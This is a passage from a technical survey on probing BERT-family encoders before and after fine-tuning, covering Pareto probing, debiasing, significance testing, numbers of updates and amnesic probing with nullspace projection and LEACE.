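Codelength combines how well a probe fits and how complex it is in one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, prefer to measure the two separately. They object that the variational code depends on its prior, which a researcher could choose to favour particular probes. They train many probes on the same vectors and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises the plot, but they advise against reporting it without the frontier itself.

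One measure of a linear probe's complexity is the nuclear norm of its weight matrix W. This is the sum of W's singular values, and it is small when the weights are small and use few directions. For a multilayer probe, the measure is its accuracy on the training set after the labels are shuffled.

Their part-of-speech results show the problem with aiming only for simplicity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText or vectors that only identify the word beat BERT at every value of the nuclear norm. A dictionary lookup is right 86% of the time in English, so a very simple probe needs little more than the word's identity. The word-identity vectors probably also had an unfair advantage, because Pimentel and colleagues trained them together with the probe but computed the norm only on W.

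On full dependency parsing, where the probe must find the word each word depends on, context matters more. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word identity. In Marathi, fastText still scored slightly higher than BERT, 0.27 to 0.25. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the usual tasks are too easy to show what encoders like BERT add.

Plotting the best probe accuracy at each level of probe complexity, before and after fine-tuning, would show at which levels accuracy falls. If the two curves meet at high complexity, only simple probes have become worse at recovering the property. The vectors from both encoders need to be on a common scale first, because doubling every number in a vector halves the weights that a linear probe needs, and so halves the nuclear norm used to measure the probe's complexity.

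### Debiased models with more extractable bias

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) applied codelength to BERT models fine-tuned for natural language inference. Such models often take a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows from the first if every word of the second also appears in the first. Debiasing methods train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then give the main model less credit for examples that the weak model can already solve.

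Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes on the [CLS] vector to detect whether all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, using a balanced dataset. On MNLI, average compression was 1.9 for pre-trained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 for the eight debiased models. Yet the debiased models relied less on word overlap as a shortcut. On test pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the ordinarily fine-tuned model reached 38.9% accuracy and the best debiased model reached 75.3%.

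Two debiased models were exceptions on another dataset, SNLI, where they had lower compression than the ordinary model but still did better on the test pairs. Across datasets and types of bias, the correlation between robustness and compression was positive in six cases out of seven, but each was calculated from only six to eight models, and none was significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence is stronger within a single method, where compression rose as Mendelson and Belinkov increased the strength of debiasing in four steps.

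"Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible" says that debiased models encode more of the bias. This doesn't follow in terms of mutual information, because word overlap is determined by the input, and any encoder that gives different inputs different vectors already retains all the information about it. The title's phrase "more accessible" is more accurate.

They also ran nine of the SentEval tasks on the MNLI models. The table gives compression, with the average of the eight debiased models in the last column.

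| Task | Random weights | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 3.00 | 2.19 | 1.49 | 2.24 |
| TreeDepth | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| TopConst | 1.68 | 2.82 | 2.41 | 2.47 |
| BShift | 1.39 | 2.41 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Tense | 1.48 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| SubjNum | 1.39 | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| ObjNum | 1.40 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| SOMO | 1.37 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
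| CoordInv | 1.37 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.50 |

The absolute compression values are probably too high. A probe that learns nothing should have a compression of about 1, but the random encoder scores close to 1.4 on most of the two-class tasks. Measuring the fixed-rate code in bits and the online code in natural-logarithm units would multiply every ratio by 1.44, which would explain the random encoder's scores. The debiased models' average BShift accuracy of 51.6%, barely above chance, is also hard to reconcile with their compression. A constant factor would not affect comparisons within a row. However, the fine-tuned model's SentLen value has a standard deviation of 1.2 and is too uncertain to interpret.

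The losses are very uneven within rows. Fine-tuning on inference made swapped words and tense much harder to extract from the [CLS] vector, but the object's number only slightly harder. It also made word overlap between the two sentences much easier to extract.

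## What probes find before and after fine-tuning

Probe accuracy can fall after fine-tuning for four reasons. The drop may be chance variation. The property may have moved to tokens or layers that the probe does not cover. It may still be in the same vectors but no longer linearly decodable, or it may be gone. Published conclusions range from no forgetting to partial erasure, and much of the disagreement comes from studies that did not separate these possibilities.

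### A test for each explanation

To know how much the score varies by chance, a researcher needs to compare the two probes sentence by sentence on the same test set and repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

To find out whether the property has moved, the researcher trains new probes at every layer with at least two pooling rules. If first-token accuracy falls by five points while mean-pooled accuracy at the same layer stays level, the other tokens still encode the property. If accuracy falls at layer 12 but not at layer 7, the encoder still computes the property by layer 7 but makes it harder for a probe to detect by layer 12.

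A multilayer probe on the same vectors tests whether fine-tuning has made information harder to decode linearly without removing it. The researcher also has to train a multilayer probe on the original encoder's vectors, because multilayer probes often score higher than linear ones on any vectors. If fine-tuning lowers linear accuracy from 83% to 75% but multilayer accuracy only from 85% to 84%, most of the information is still there in a non-linear form. If both fall by eight points, a change of form does not explain the fall, unless a larger probe could decode the new form.

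No test shows directly that fine-tuning has removed a property from an encoder. If the encoder still gives different sentences different vectors, it has lost no information in the information-theoretic sense. Calling a property "gone" therefore has to mean that no probe up to a stated size beats a stated baseline, at any layer or with any of the pooling rules tried. A single linear probe on the last layer can't establish this.

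### How large a change has to be

If a probe is right on 80% of 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004,

or 0.4 points. For the difference between two such probes on separate test sets, it is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57 points, so a change would have to exceed 1.1 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

A before-and-after study normally evaluates both probes on the same sentences, which allows a more sensitive paired test. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 sentences falls from 80% to 79%, with 600 sentences that only the old probe gets right and 500 that only the new probe gets right. The difference of 100 sentences has a standard error of about √(600 + 500) = 33, so the fall is three standard errors. McNemar's test gives χ² = 9.1, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. An unpaired test on the same scores would put the fall at only 1.75 standard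 errors, which is not significant at that level.

Neither calculation includes the variation between fine-tuning runs. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, report that their probing scores varied by ±0.5 points between probing runs, ±0.7 between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint, and ±1.0 between separately pre-trained encoders. If these are standard deviations, and the 0.7 already includes variation between probes, one comparison of an original encoder with one fine-tuned copy has a standard error of about

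√(0.5² + 0.7² + 0.33²) = 0.92 points.

A change would then have to exceed about 1.8 points to stand out. The figures behind this threshold come from other probing tasks, but accuracy on SentEval tasks seems to vary by a similar amount. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) repeated several randomly chosen SentEval experiments with three seeds, and accuracy stayed within ±1.0.

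Repeating the fine-tuning reduces the uncertainty about its effect on probe accuracy. Suppose five runs change accuracy by −0.4, −1.9, −0.2, −1.5 and −1.0 points. The mean is −1.0, the standard deviation is 0.72, and the standard error of the mean is 0.72 / √5 = 0.32. The 95% interval is −1.0 ± 0.9, so accuracy probably falls slightly. A researcher with only one run could have reported anything from no change (the third run) to a fall of nearly two points (the second).

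Making many comparisons can also produce false positives. A study that tests 12 layers on four probing tasks makes 48 comparisons per fine-tuned encoder, and two or three of them should be significant at the 5% level even if fine-tuning has changed nothing.

### Three encoders and four fine-tuning tasks

Mosbach and colleagues compared the base-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa resembles BERT but was pre-trained for longer on more text, without a sentence-level objective. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. They fine-tuned each encoder on four tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA, 8,600 training examples), classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2, 67,000), deciding whether one passage follows from another (RTE, 2,500), and finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD, 87,000).

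They then trained linear probes at every layer to detect swapped words (BShift), reversed clauses (CoordInv) and replaced words (SOMO). The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over layers 7 to 12, first for first-token pooling and then for mean pooling.

| Encoder and probing task | CoLA | SST-2 | RTE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BShift | +4.73 / +1.45 | −4.63 / −3.24 | −0.39 / −0.31 | −1.50 / −1.66 |
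| BERT, CoordInv | +1.90 / +0.29 | −1.15 / −0.85 | −0.36 / +0.13 | +0.56 / +0.10 |
| BERT, SOMO | +0.26 / −0.29 | −1.28 / −1.09 | +0.38 / +0.01 | −1.89 / −1.73 |
| RoBERTa, BShift | +5.35 / +1.74 | −7.22 / −4.87 | +0.44 / −1.32 | −4.33 / −3.09 |
| RoBERTa, CoordInv | +1.84 / +0.02 | −0.63 / −3.83 | +3.27 / −0.48 | +0.50 / +0.05 |
| RoBERTa, SOMO | +1.05 / −0.55 | −2.40 / −3.61 | +1.22 / −1.96 | −3.01 / −3.58 |
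| ALBERT, BShift | +3.39 / +0.66 | −5.15 / −2.73 | −0.43 / −0.82 | −3.46 / −3.11 |
| ALBERT, CoordInv | −1.53 / −1.19 | −2.87 / −1.53 | −0.44 / −0.38 | +0.92 / −0.27 |
| ALBERT, SOMO | −1.39 / −1.40 | −2.75 / −2.82 | +0.17 / −0.85 | −2.91 / −3.18 |

Of these 72 averages, 24 are larger than two points in either direction, compared with only one of 72 in layers 0 to 6. Fine-tuning therefore mostly affects the upper layers, and two thirds of the effects there are small enough that they could be due to run-to-run variation.

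The four large rises all occur with first-token pooling. For RoBERTa on BShift, fine-tuning on CoLA adds 5.35 points with the first token but 1.74 with the mean. Before fine-tuning, the mean generally gave better results than the first token, which rarely overtook it even after fine-tuning. The simplest explanation is that the other tokens already carried the information and fine-tuning gathered it in the first token, because the classifier is trained on that token. RoBERTa's rise of 3.27 points on CoordInv after fine-tuning on RTE fits this explanation. RoBERTa had no sentence-level objective in pre-training, so its first token was a poor input for that task, and the mean-pooled probe did not improve.

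The twenty large drops in accuracy all follow fine-tuning on SST-2 or SQuAD, and they occur with both first-token and mean pooling. After fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa's BShift accuracy drops by 7.22 points with first-token pooling and 4.87 with mean pooling, so information moving from the first token to other tokens can explain at most part of the drop. With mean pooling, accuracy in the lower layers drops by only 0.23 points, so those layers still contain the word-order information they had before.

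Mosbach and colleagues measured attention to test the idea that the first token collects information. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each token's new vector draws on every other token. The entropy of the weights is highest when they are equal. For six tokens, the maximum is 2.58 bits. If one token gets 95% of the weight and the others get 1% each, the entropy is 0.40 bits.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA twice, once with a classifier on the first token and once with one on the mean. With the first-token classifier, the entropy of the first token's attention rose sharply in the last three layers. With the mean, it changed little and even fell in the last layer. They also used the earth mover's distance to measure how much attention weight had moved and how far. The largest change was at the first token in layers 11 and 12, again with the first-token classifier. This supports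 the explanation for the rises, but only for one encoder and one fine-tuning task. Broader attention also does not show what information the token collected.

To investigate the falls in probing accuracy, they measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about hidden words. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. They put the original word-prediction layer back on top of the fine-tuned encoders and tested them on Wikipedia text, with five runs per model. Perplexity rose during fine-tuning, and rose more with SST-2 than with CoLA. They then replaced the fine-tuned layers with the original ones, starting from the top, and found that the last layers caused most of the rise.

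However, perplexity can't show whether the encoder lost anything. The word-prediction layer was trained on the old vectors, so its predictions would get worse even if fine-tuning had only rotated them. Also, one pass over SST-2 updates the weights nearly eight times as often as one pass over CoLA. Mosbach and colleagues accept that the analysis doesn't show whether the changes help or harm how the encoder represents linguistic knowledge. They leave open whether fine-tuning on SST-2 removes the probed knowledge or only makes it linearly inseparable. The obvious next test would have been to train multilayer probes on the same vectors.

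### The number of updates

The four fine-tuning tasks in that study differ in training-set size as well as content. Mehrafarin and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning BERT-base on each of five tasks with either the full training set or a sample of 7,000, 2,500 or 1,000 examples, for up to five passes over the data. The tasks were CoLA, SST-2, the inference task MNLI, and two tasks in which the model decides whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same. The researchers then trained linear probes for four SentEval tasks. The table gives the change in BShift accuracy at the last layer, where the original BERT scored 83.23%.

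| Fine-tuning task | Full training set | Change, full set | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,500 | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |
| MRPC | 3,600 | −3.87 | – | −3.45 | −2.31 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
| QQP | 364,000 | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |

After fine-tuning on all of QQP, accuracy fell to 54.11%, about four points above chance. With 7,000 examples it fell by 5.70 points, about as much as with the full SST-2 set. Most of the difference between full QQP and full SST-2 therefore comes from the amount of training, but someone who compared only the full sets might conclude that recognising duplicate questions does far more damage to knowledge of word order than judging film reviews. SOMO accuracy followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, falling by 10.45 points after full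 QQP and 0.65 after 7,000 examples.

The encoder retained some word-order information even after fine-tuning on the full QQP dataset. Probe accuracy fell from 76% to about 63% at layer 7 and rose slightly at layer 2. However, layer 2 accuracy was only 53.60% in the original BERT, so the lower layers had little of this information to begin with.

A larger training set brings both more varied examples and more updates. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for one pass over all of QQP or MNLI and compared it with models given the same number of updates on 7,000 or 2,500 examples. One pass over QQP equals about 146 passes over the smallest sample. BShift accuracy at the last layer was 73.25% after one pass over QQP, and the small-sample models differed from this by 0.1 and 1.8 points. For MNLI it was 65.82%, and the differences were 1.5 and 1.6 points. How much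 the models changed therefore depended on the number of updates and hardly on the variety of the data.

The fine-tuning task affects both the direction of the change in probing accuracy and how quickly it happens, although Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that different tasks have almost the same effect when their training sets are equal in size. In their own results with 7,000 examples per task, CoLA raised BShift accuracy by 6.09 points and MNLI lowered it by 8.84. Of the two large tasks, MNLI lowered accuracy by about 17 points in a single pass and only two more with longer training, whereas QQP lowered it by 10 points in one pass and another 19 with longer training.

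The results of Mosbach and colleagues fit this mixed account. Their batch size of 32 and number of passes imply about 230 updates for RTE, 800 for CoLA, 2,100 for SST-2 and 8,200 for SQuAD. All the large falls in accuracy followed fine-tuning on SST-2 or SQuAD, the two tasks with the most updates. But SQuAD lowered BShift accuracy less than SST-2 did in five of six comparisons, despite having nearly four times as many updates.

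A fair comparison of two fine-tuning tasks therefore matches them by number of updates. The researcher uses the same batch size and learning rate for both, saves each encoder after, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 updates, and compares the probe results at each count. Plotting probe accuracy against updates also shows whether accuracy has stopped falling, which a single measurement at the end can't show. Stopping each run at its best validation score makes the comparison unequal, because the runs then end after different numbers of updates.

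Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether further fine-tuning can undo a change. They trained BERT on SST-2, then CoLA, then SST-2 again, and in other orders. Probing accuracy ended up close to what the last task alone would have produced. With QQP and MRPC, the larger task dominated, and training on the 3,600 MRPC pairs after QQP left BShift accuracy at QQP's low level. The SST-2 and CoLA result does not prove that knowledge of word order survived training on SST-2, because CoLA's grammaticality labels could have taught it again. A better test would use a task that does not reward attention to word order. MRPC after QQP comes closest, and it did not restore BShift accuracy, but it also involved very few updates.

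### Why the BERT studies disagree

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing, and concluded that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting. They tested the models with edge probing, in which a classifier labels given words or spans. Across eight properties, F1 scores mostly fell by 0.2 to 3 points. The largest falls were 2.90 points for semantic roles (who did what to whom) after fine-tuning on SQuAD and 2.53 points for relations between entities after fine-tuning on parsing. Fine-tuning on parsing also raised the score for phrase labels by 4.35 points.

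They describe these effects as comparable to the ±0.7-point variation between fine-tuning runs, which is true of many of them but not of a drop of 2.90 points. Their comparison with a lexical baseline, which ignores context, gives a better sense of scale. For semantic roles, context added 13.57 points before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on SQuAD removed about a fifth of that gain. For phrase labels, fine-tuning on MNLI removed about a tenth of the gain from context.

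Mehrafarin and colleagues also fine-tuned the same size of BERT on MNLI, and BShift accuracy fell by 19.52 points, more than half of its margin over chance. The two results are compatible because the probes test different properties and read different vectors. A word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, and an edge probe reads that word's own hidden state, so much of the score should hold as long as the hidden state still identifies the word. Detecting a swap requires information about word order, which the SentEval probe has to get from a single vector for the whole sentence.

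Merchant and colleagues also compared encoders without probes. They computed the similarity between every pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens, first in the original encoder and then in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation at the second-to-last layer was still 0.84 on Wikipedia sentences, but the vectors changed considerably more on text from the fine-tuning task. SentEval sentences come from novels, so probing a film-review classifier with them may understate how much fine-tuning changed the way it represents film reviews. A second probing set made from reviews would show whether it does.

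In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) explicitly dispute the claim that fine-tuning is conservative. They used a structural probe, which learns a linear transformation of the token vectors so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the parse tree. They then joined the closest words to form a predicted tree and scored it by the share of true links it contained. They probed layer 7 at 30 points during fine-tuning on six tasks and averaged five seeds per task.

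Fine-tuning on parsing tasks quickly improved the syntax trees that the probe recovered. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging made them steadily worse, perhaps because the tag of most English words is clear from the word and its neighbours. Paraphrase detection, question answering and semantic role labelling also lowered the probe's score, and semantic role labelling lowered it by around 12 points at the start of fine-tuning. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues still describe the syntax as mostly preserved in these three tasks, partly because the rank order of distances between words stayed stable.

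Merchant and colleagues had used the same probe on BERT after fine-tuning on SQuAD and on parsing, and found that scores changed in the same directions, with tree scores falling while rank orders stayed stable. The studies disagree mainly because some tasks, especially tagging, appear in only one of them, and because they word their results differently. A 12-point fall in correct links can be reported as either "preserved" or "forgotten" if nobody set a threshold in advance.

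In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) probed BERT for 68 numerical features, such as sentence length, parse depth and the share of past-tense verbs. They fine-tuned it on ten tasks. In each task, BERT classified single sentences from English essays by whether the writer's native language was Italian or one other language. A linear regression predicted each feature from the first token's representation, and the score was the rank correlation between predicted and true values. Scores fell after fine-tuning, mostly in the upper layers, and they concluded that BERT tends to lose precision in encoding these features.

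The size of the loss depended on the language pair. For the ratio of distinct words to all words, the correlation fell by 0.20 after training on Spanish and Italian writers, but by 0.075 after training on Korean and Italian writers. Spanish was the hardest language to tell from Italian, with 70% accuracy, and Korean the easiest, with 86%. All ten tasks used sentences from the same number of essays, so these differences are further evidence that the task matters even when the amount of data is about the same. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that BERT has to store more task-specific information when the languages are similar.

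Their probe read only the first token, which fine-tuning for classification changes most directly, so the results can't show whether precision was lost or the information moved to other tokens. The significance results are also hard to interpret. They marked many of the falls as not significant, including the fall of 0.20, yet marked a fall of 0.018 for sentence length as significant. The rank-sum test they used treats the two sets of results as independent samples, but both sets came from the same sentences, so a paired test would have suited them better.

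Mehrafarin and colleagues report that *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) found that fine-tuning transfers most linguistic knowledge to the lower layers and leaves the higher ones free for the task. Showing a transfer would require probe performance to rise in the lower layers as well as fall in the upper ones. The SentEval tasks show a clear fall but no clear rise. The largest average gain that Mosbach and colleagues found in layers 0 to 6 was 1.55 points, for ALBERT fine-tuned on CoLA, and the upper layers gained there as well. For these tasks, it is more accurate to say that the lower layers keep the knowledge they had than that they receive it from the upper layers.

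Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, come closest to addressing the question that Mosbach and colleagues left open, because they combined two-hidden-layer probes with a direct analysis of the geometry. Their method groups the vectors into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and no two overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the examples. They also measured the distance between each cluster and its nearest neighbour.

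One probed property is the function of a preposition, such as whether it marks a place or a time. A probe on the original BERT-base scored 87.75%. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions in one class, lowered this to 83.24%, a larger drop than the usual variation between runs. The distance between labels shrank for all 40 labels, so a probe could still fit the training examples but made more mistakes on new ones. A loss of linear decodability does not explain the drop, because the probe was non-linear and the examples remained linearly separable.

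A drop in probe accuracy doesn't by itself show that a property is "no longer linearly separable", since accuracy can fall while the training examples stay separable. Separability also means little with few examples, because a linear classifier can nearly always separate a few hundred points in 768 dimensions, whatever their labels.

Zhou and Srikumar found one case in which fine-tuning on a property made it harder to probe. Fine-tuning a smaller BERT on preposition function lowered probe accuracy on that property from 86.26% to 85.08%. The correlation between how the labels were arranged in the training examples and in the test examples also fell, from 0.82 to 0.44. They do not draw a firm conclusion from a single case, but it suggests training the probe on sentences that the encoder did not see in fine-tuning. Otherwise the probe learns from unusually well-separated vectors and may do worse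 on ordinary ones.

### Studies from 2026

All the studies above date from 2020 to 2022 and use BERT or its close relatives. Newer work repeats some of their findings in other settings. Karnysheva and colleagues tested eight encoders pre-trained on molecules written as strings of characters. They fine-tuned the encoders to predict how well a molecule dissolves in fats or in water, and ran linear probes on the first token at every layer. Each of their 78 probing tasks was to detect whether a molecule contains a certain substructure. After they left out substructures that were too rare in the fine-tuning data, 60 tasks remained for solubility in fats and 39 for solubility in water.

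Fine-tuning changed the probe scores less than pre-training had, and mostly in the upper layers. The comparison did not control for the number of training steps, so the smaller effect may only reflect fewer updates. The fine-tuning sets contained 4,200 and 1,127 molecules, while some of the encoders had been pre-trained on hundreds of millions.

Their comparison between substructures does not have this problem, because all of them are probed in the same fine-tuned encoder. Probe scores changed more for substructures known to affect solubility in fats than for the rest. Scores for carboxylic acids, which strongly reduce this solubility, rose in nearly all the pre-trained encoders. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning task affects what becomes easier to extract, although the four carboxylic-acid probing tasks overlap and so are not independent confirmations. In encoders that started from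 random weights, fine-tuning mostly lowered the scores in the upper layers. Karnysheva and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes knowledge of substructures more robust to fine-tuning.

Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, report a much larger effect. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual encoder, to classify the sentiment of reviews. In one version, the attention-pooling step could use each word's grammatical relation, such as *subject* or *determiner*, during training. They then froze the encoders and trained a linear probe to predict these relations from the token vectors of English hotel reviews. The probe scored 29.8% on this version and 46.2% on a baseline trained on sentiment alone. They attribute the lower score to fine-tuning partly erasing the syntax learned in pre-training, because the encoder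 did not need to keep grammatical information that the pooling step supplied.

The 16-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, which is about 0.9 points for each score on 3,042 test tokens. But both encoders were fine-tuned, and Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez did not probe the original XLM-RoBERTa, so there is no score from before fine-tuning to measure a loss against. They also trained each version with a single seed and stopped at the best validation score, so the two encoders may have received different numbers of updates.

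The scores for individual relations suggest that something other than syntax changed as well. Accuracy on punctuation was 79.0% for the baseline and 26.3% for the other version, although a punctuation mark is recognisable without any grammar. The probe may have fitted these vectors badly. It trained for 30 passes in batches of 1,024 tokens, which is only about 300 updates if the training reviews had as many labelled tokens as the test reviews. Training the probe until its accuracy stopped improving, and applying it to the original encoder and several fine-tuned copies of each version, would show how much of the gap is due to erasure.

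## Information that is present and information the model uses

A probe can show that a film-review classifier's vectors still carry tense after fine-tuning, but the probe's score alone can't show that the classifier kept tense because judging reviews requires it. The probe and the classifier's output layer are separate functions of the same vector, and the score measures only the probe's performance.

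### Decodable, used and needed

A property is *decodable* from a layer if a stated probe predicts it from that layer's vectors better than a stated baseline does. A model *uses* the property if changing only what the vectors encode about it changes the model's output. A model *needs* the property if its task accuracy falls when the property is not available in any form.

A simple example shows the difference between information that is present, used, and needed. Suppose an encoder represents each review as two numbers, m and t, where m is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and t is 1 for past tense and −1 for present. The classifier answers "positive" if its score is above zero. If the score is m, a linear probe can still read tense from t with 100% accuracy, but changing t has no effect on the score. If the score is m + 0.2t, the classifier uses tense, because changing t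 moves every score by 0.4, but it doesn't need tense, because m alone still determines every answer.

Trained networks also carry information they don't use for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half the strings, they inserted a *c* at a random later position, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe on the network's vectors detected the *c* well above chance. Varying the network's hidden size between 10 and 600 units left task accuracy about the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller networks. Spare room in the vector therefore seems to help unused information survive. A BERT-base vector has 768 numbers and a film-review label takes one bit, so a fine-tuned encoder has plenty of spare room.

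### Training data in which a property cannot help

In their main experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on real text selected so that the probed property could not help with the task. The task, MultiNLI (MNLI), is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same for all three answers, so it could not help distinguish them. They built similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

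For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the ordinary data. They ran three SentEval tasks on every encoder, using a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units. Each cell gives probe accuracy in per cent after ordinary training, then after controlled training. The majority baseline is 50%.

| Encoder | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 → 82.2 | 76.6 → 75.7 | 75.5 → 74.4 |
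| BiLSTM, average | 82.9 → 82.8 | 79.5 → 78.8 | 76.1 → 75.5 |
| BiLSTM-max | 81.1 → 81.0 | 78.6 → 79.5 | 74.8 → 72.4 |
| BiLSTM-last | 80.4 → 78.4 | 81.5 → 78.9 | 72.7 → 72.8 |

Controlled training lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Accuracy falls in ten of the twelve comparisons, so it may be slightly higher when a property is useful to the encoder. But every encoder still scores at least 22 points above the baseline when the property could not have helped it.

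Most of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on all of MultiNLI starting from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy for the summed vectors fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Even with random starting vectors, accuracy in the smaller tense sets was almost the same after controlled training (61.4%) as after ordinary training (61.3%).

The control was imperfect because the parser rules that selected the sentences agree with SentEval's tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. The encoders are also older and simpler than BERT. The problem is probably worse for BERT because it begins fine-tuning with everything it learned in pre-training, not just word vectors.

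Testing the claim that a fine-tuned encoder retained tense because its task requires it takes a second encoder, fine-tuned on reviews in which tense can't help. If a probe recovers tense equally well from both, the task's demands don't explain why the first encoder retained it. A property can even be easier to extract from models that rely on it less, as Mendelson and Belinkov found for word overlap in debiased models.

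### Removing a property from the vectors

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the property and see whether the model performs worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. Train a linear probe for the property on the frozen vectors. In the simplest case, it has one weight vector, w.
2. Subtract from each vector h its component along w, which gives h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)w. For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), this is (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). The product w·h′ is now zero for every sentence, so this probe can no longer tell them apart.
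3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors. It usually finds the property again along another direction, so remove that direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe scores no more than one point above the majority baseline.
5. Pass the changed vectors through the rest of the model and measure its accuracy on its own task.

With several labels, each round removes about one direction per label. Removing many directions damages any vector, so Elazar and colleagues added a control that removes the same number of random directions. In a second control, they attached the true label to each changed vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the removed property can account for the drop in accuracy.

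They tested BERT-base without fine-tuning. They removed six properties from its last layer and measured how well it predicted words that were visible in the input. Its accuracy before the removal was 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
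|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can easily find but the model does not use in its last layer. Removing them from that layer very slightly improves word prediction. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, removal from the middle layers hurt prediction most, though the loss for phrase starts was small.

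Coarse part of speech seems to matter, because removing it lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by about 4. The loss is much larger for some word classes than others. With the target word hidden, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Without part-of-speech information, BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns or verbs.

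Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy does not correlate with the effect of removing it (rank correlation close to zero, p = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The loss in word accuracy also ranks the properties in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed. If we measure the effect as the gap between random and targeted removal, the correlation rises to about 0.58, which is still not significant. The experiment shows that a property can have a high probe score even when the model doesn't use it, but it can't show that scores and use are unrelated in general.

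INLP can remove much more than the property it targets. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random also destroys nearly everything. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. In that run, random removal did more damage than INLP for grammatical relations and fine part of speech, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses either.

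They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label. That direction is the difference between the average vector for the label and the average for all others. Removing 45 directions for fine part of speech lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%. Removing 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered it to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random ones. LEACE, which is designed to remove all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy less but showed the same pattern. BERT therefore appears to use both properties, but much less than the near-total loss of accuracy under INLP suggested.

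### When removal damages the task itself

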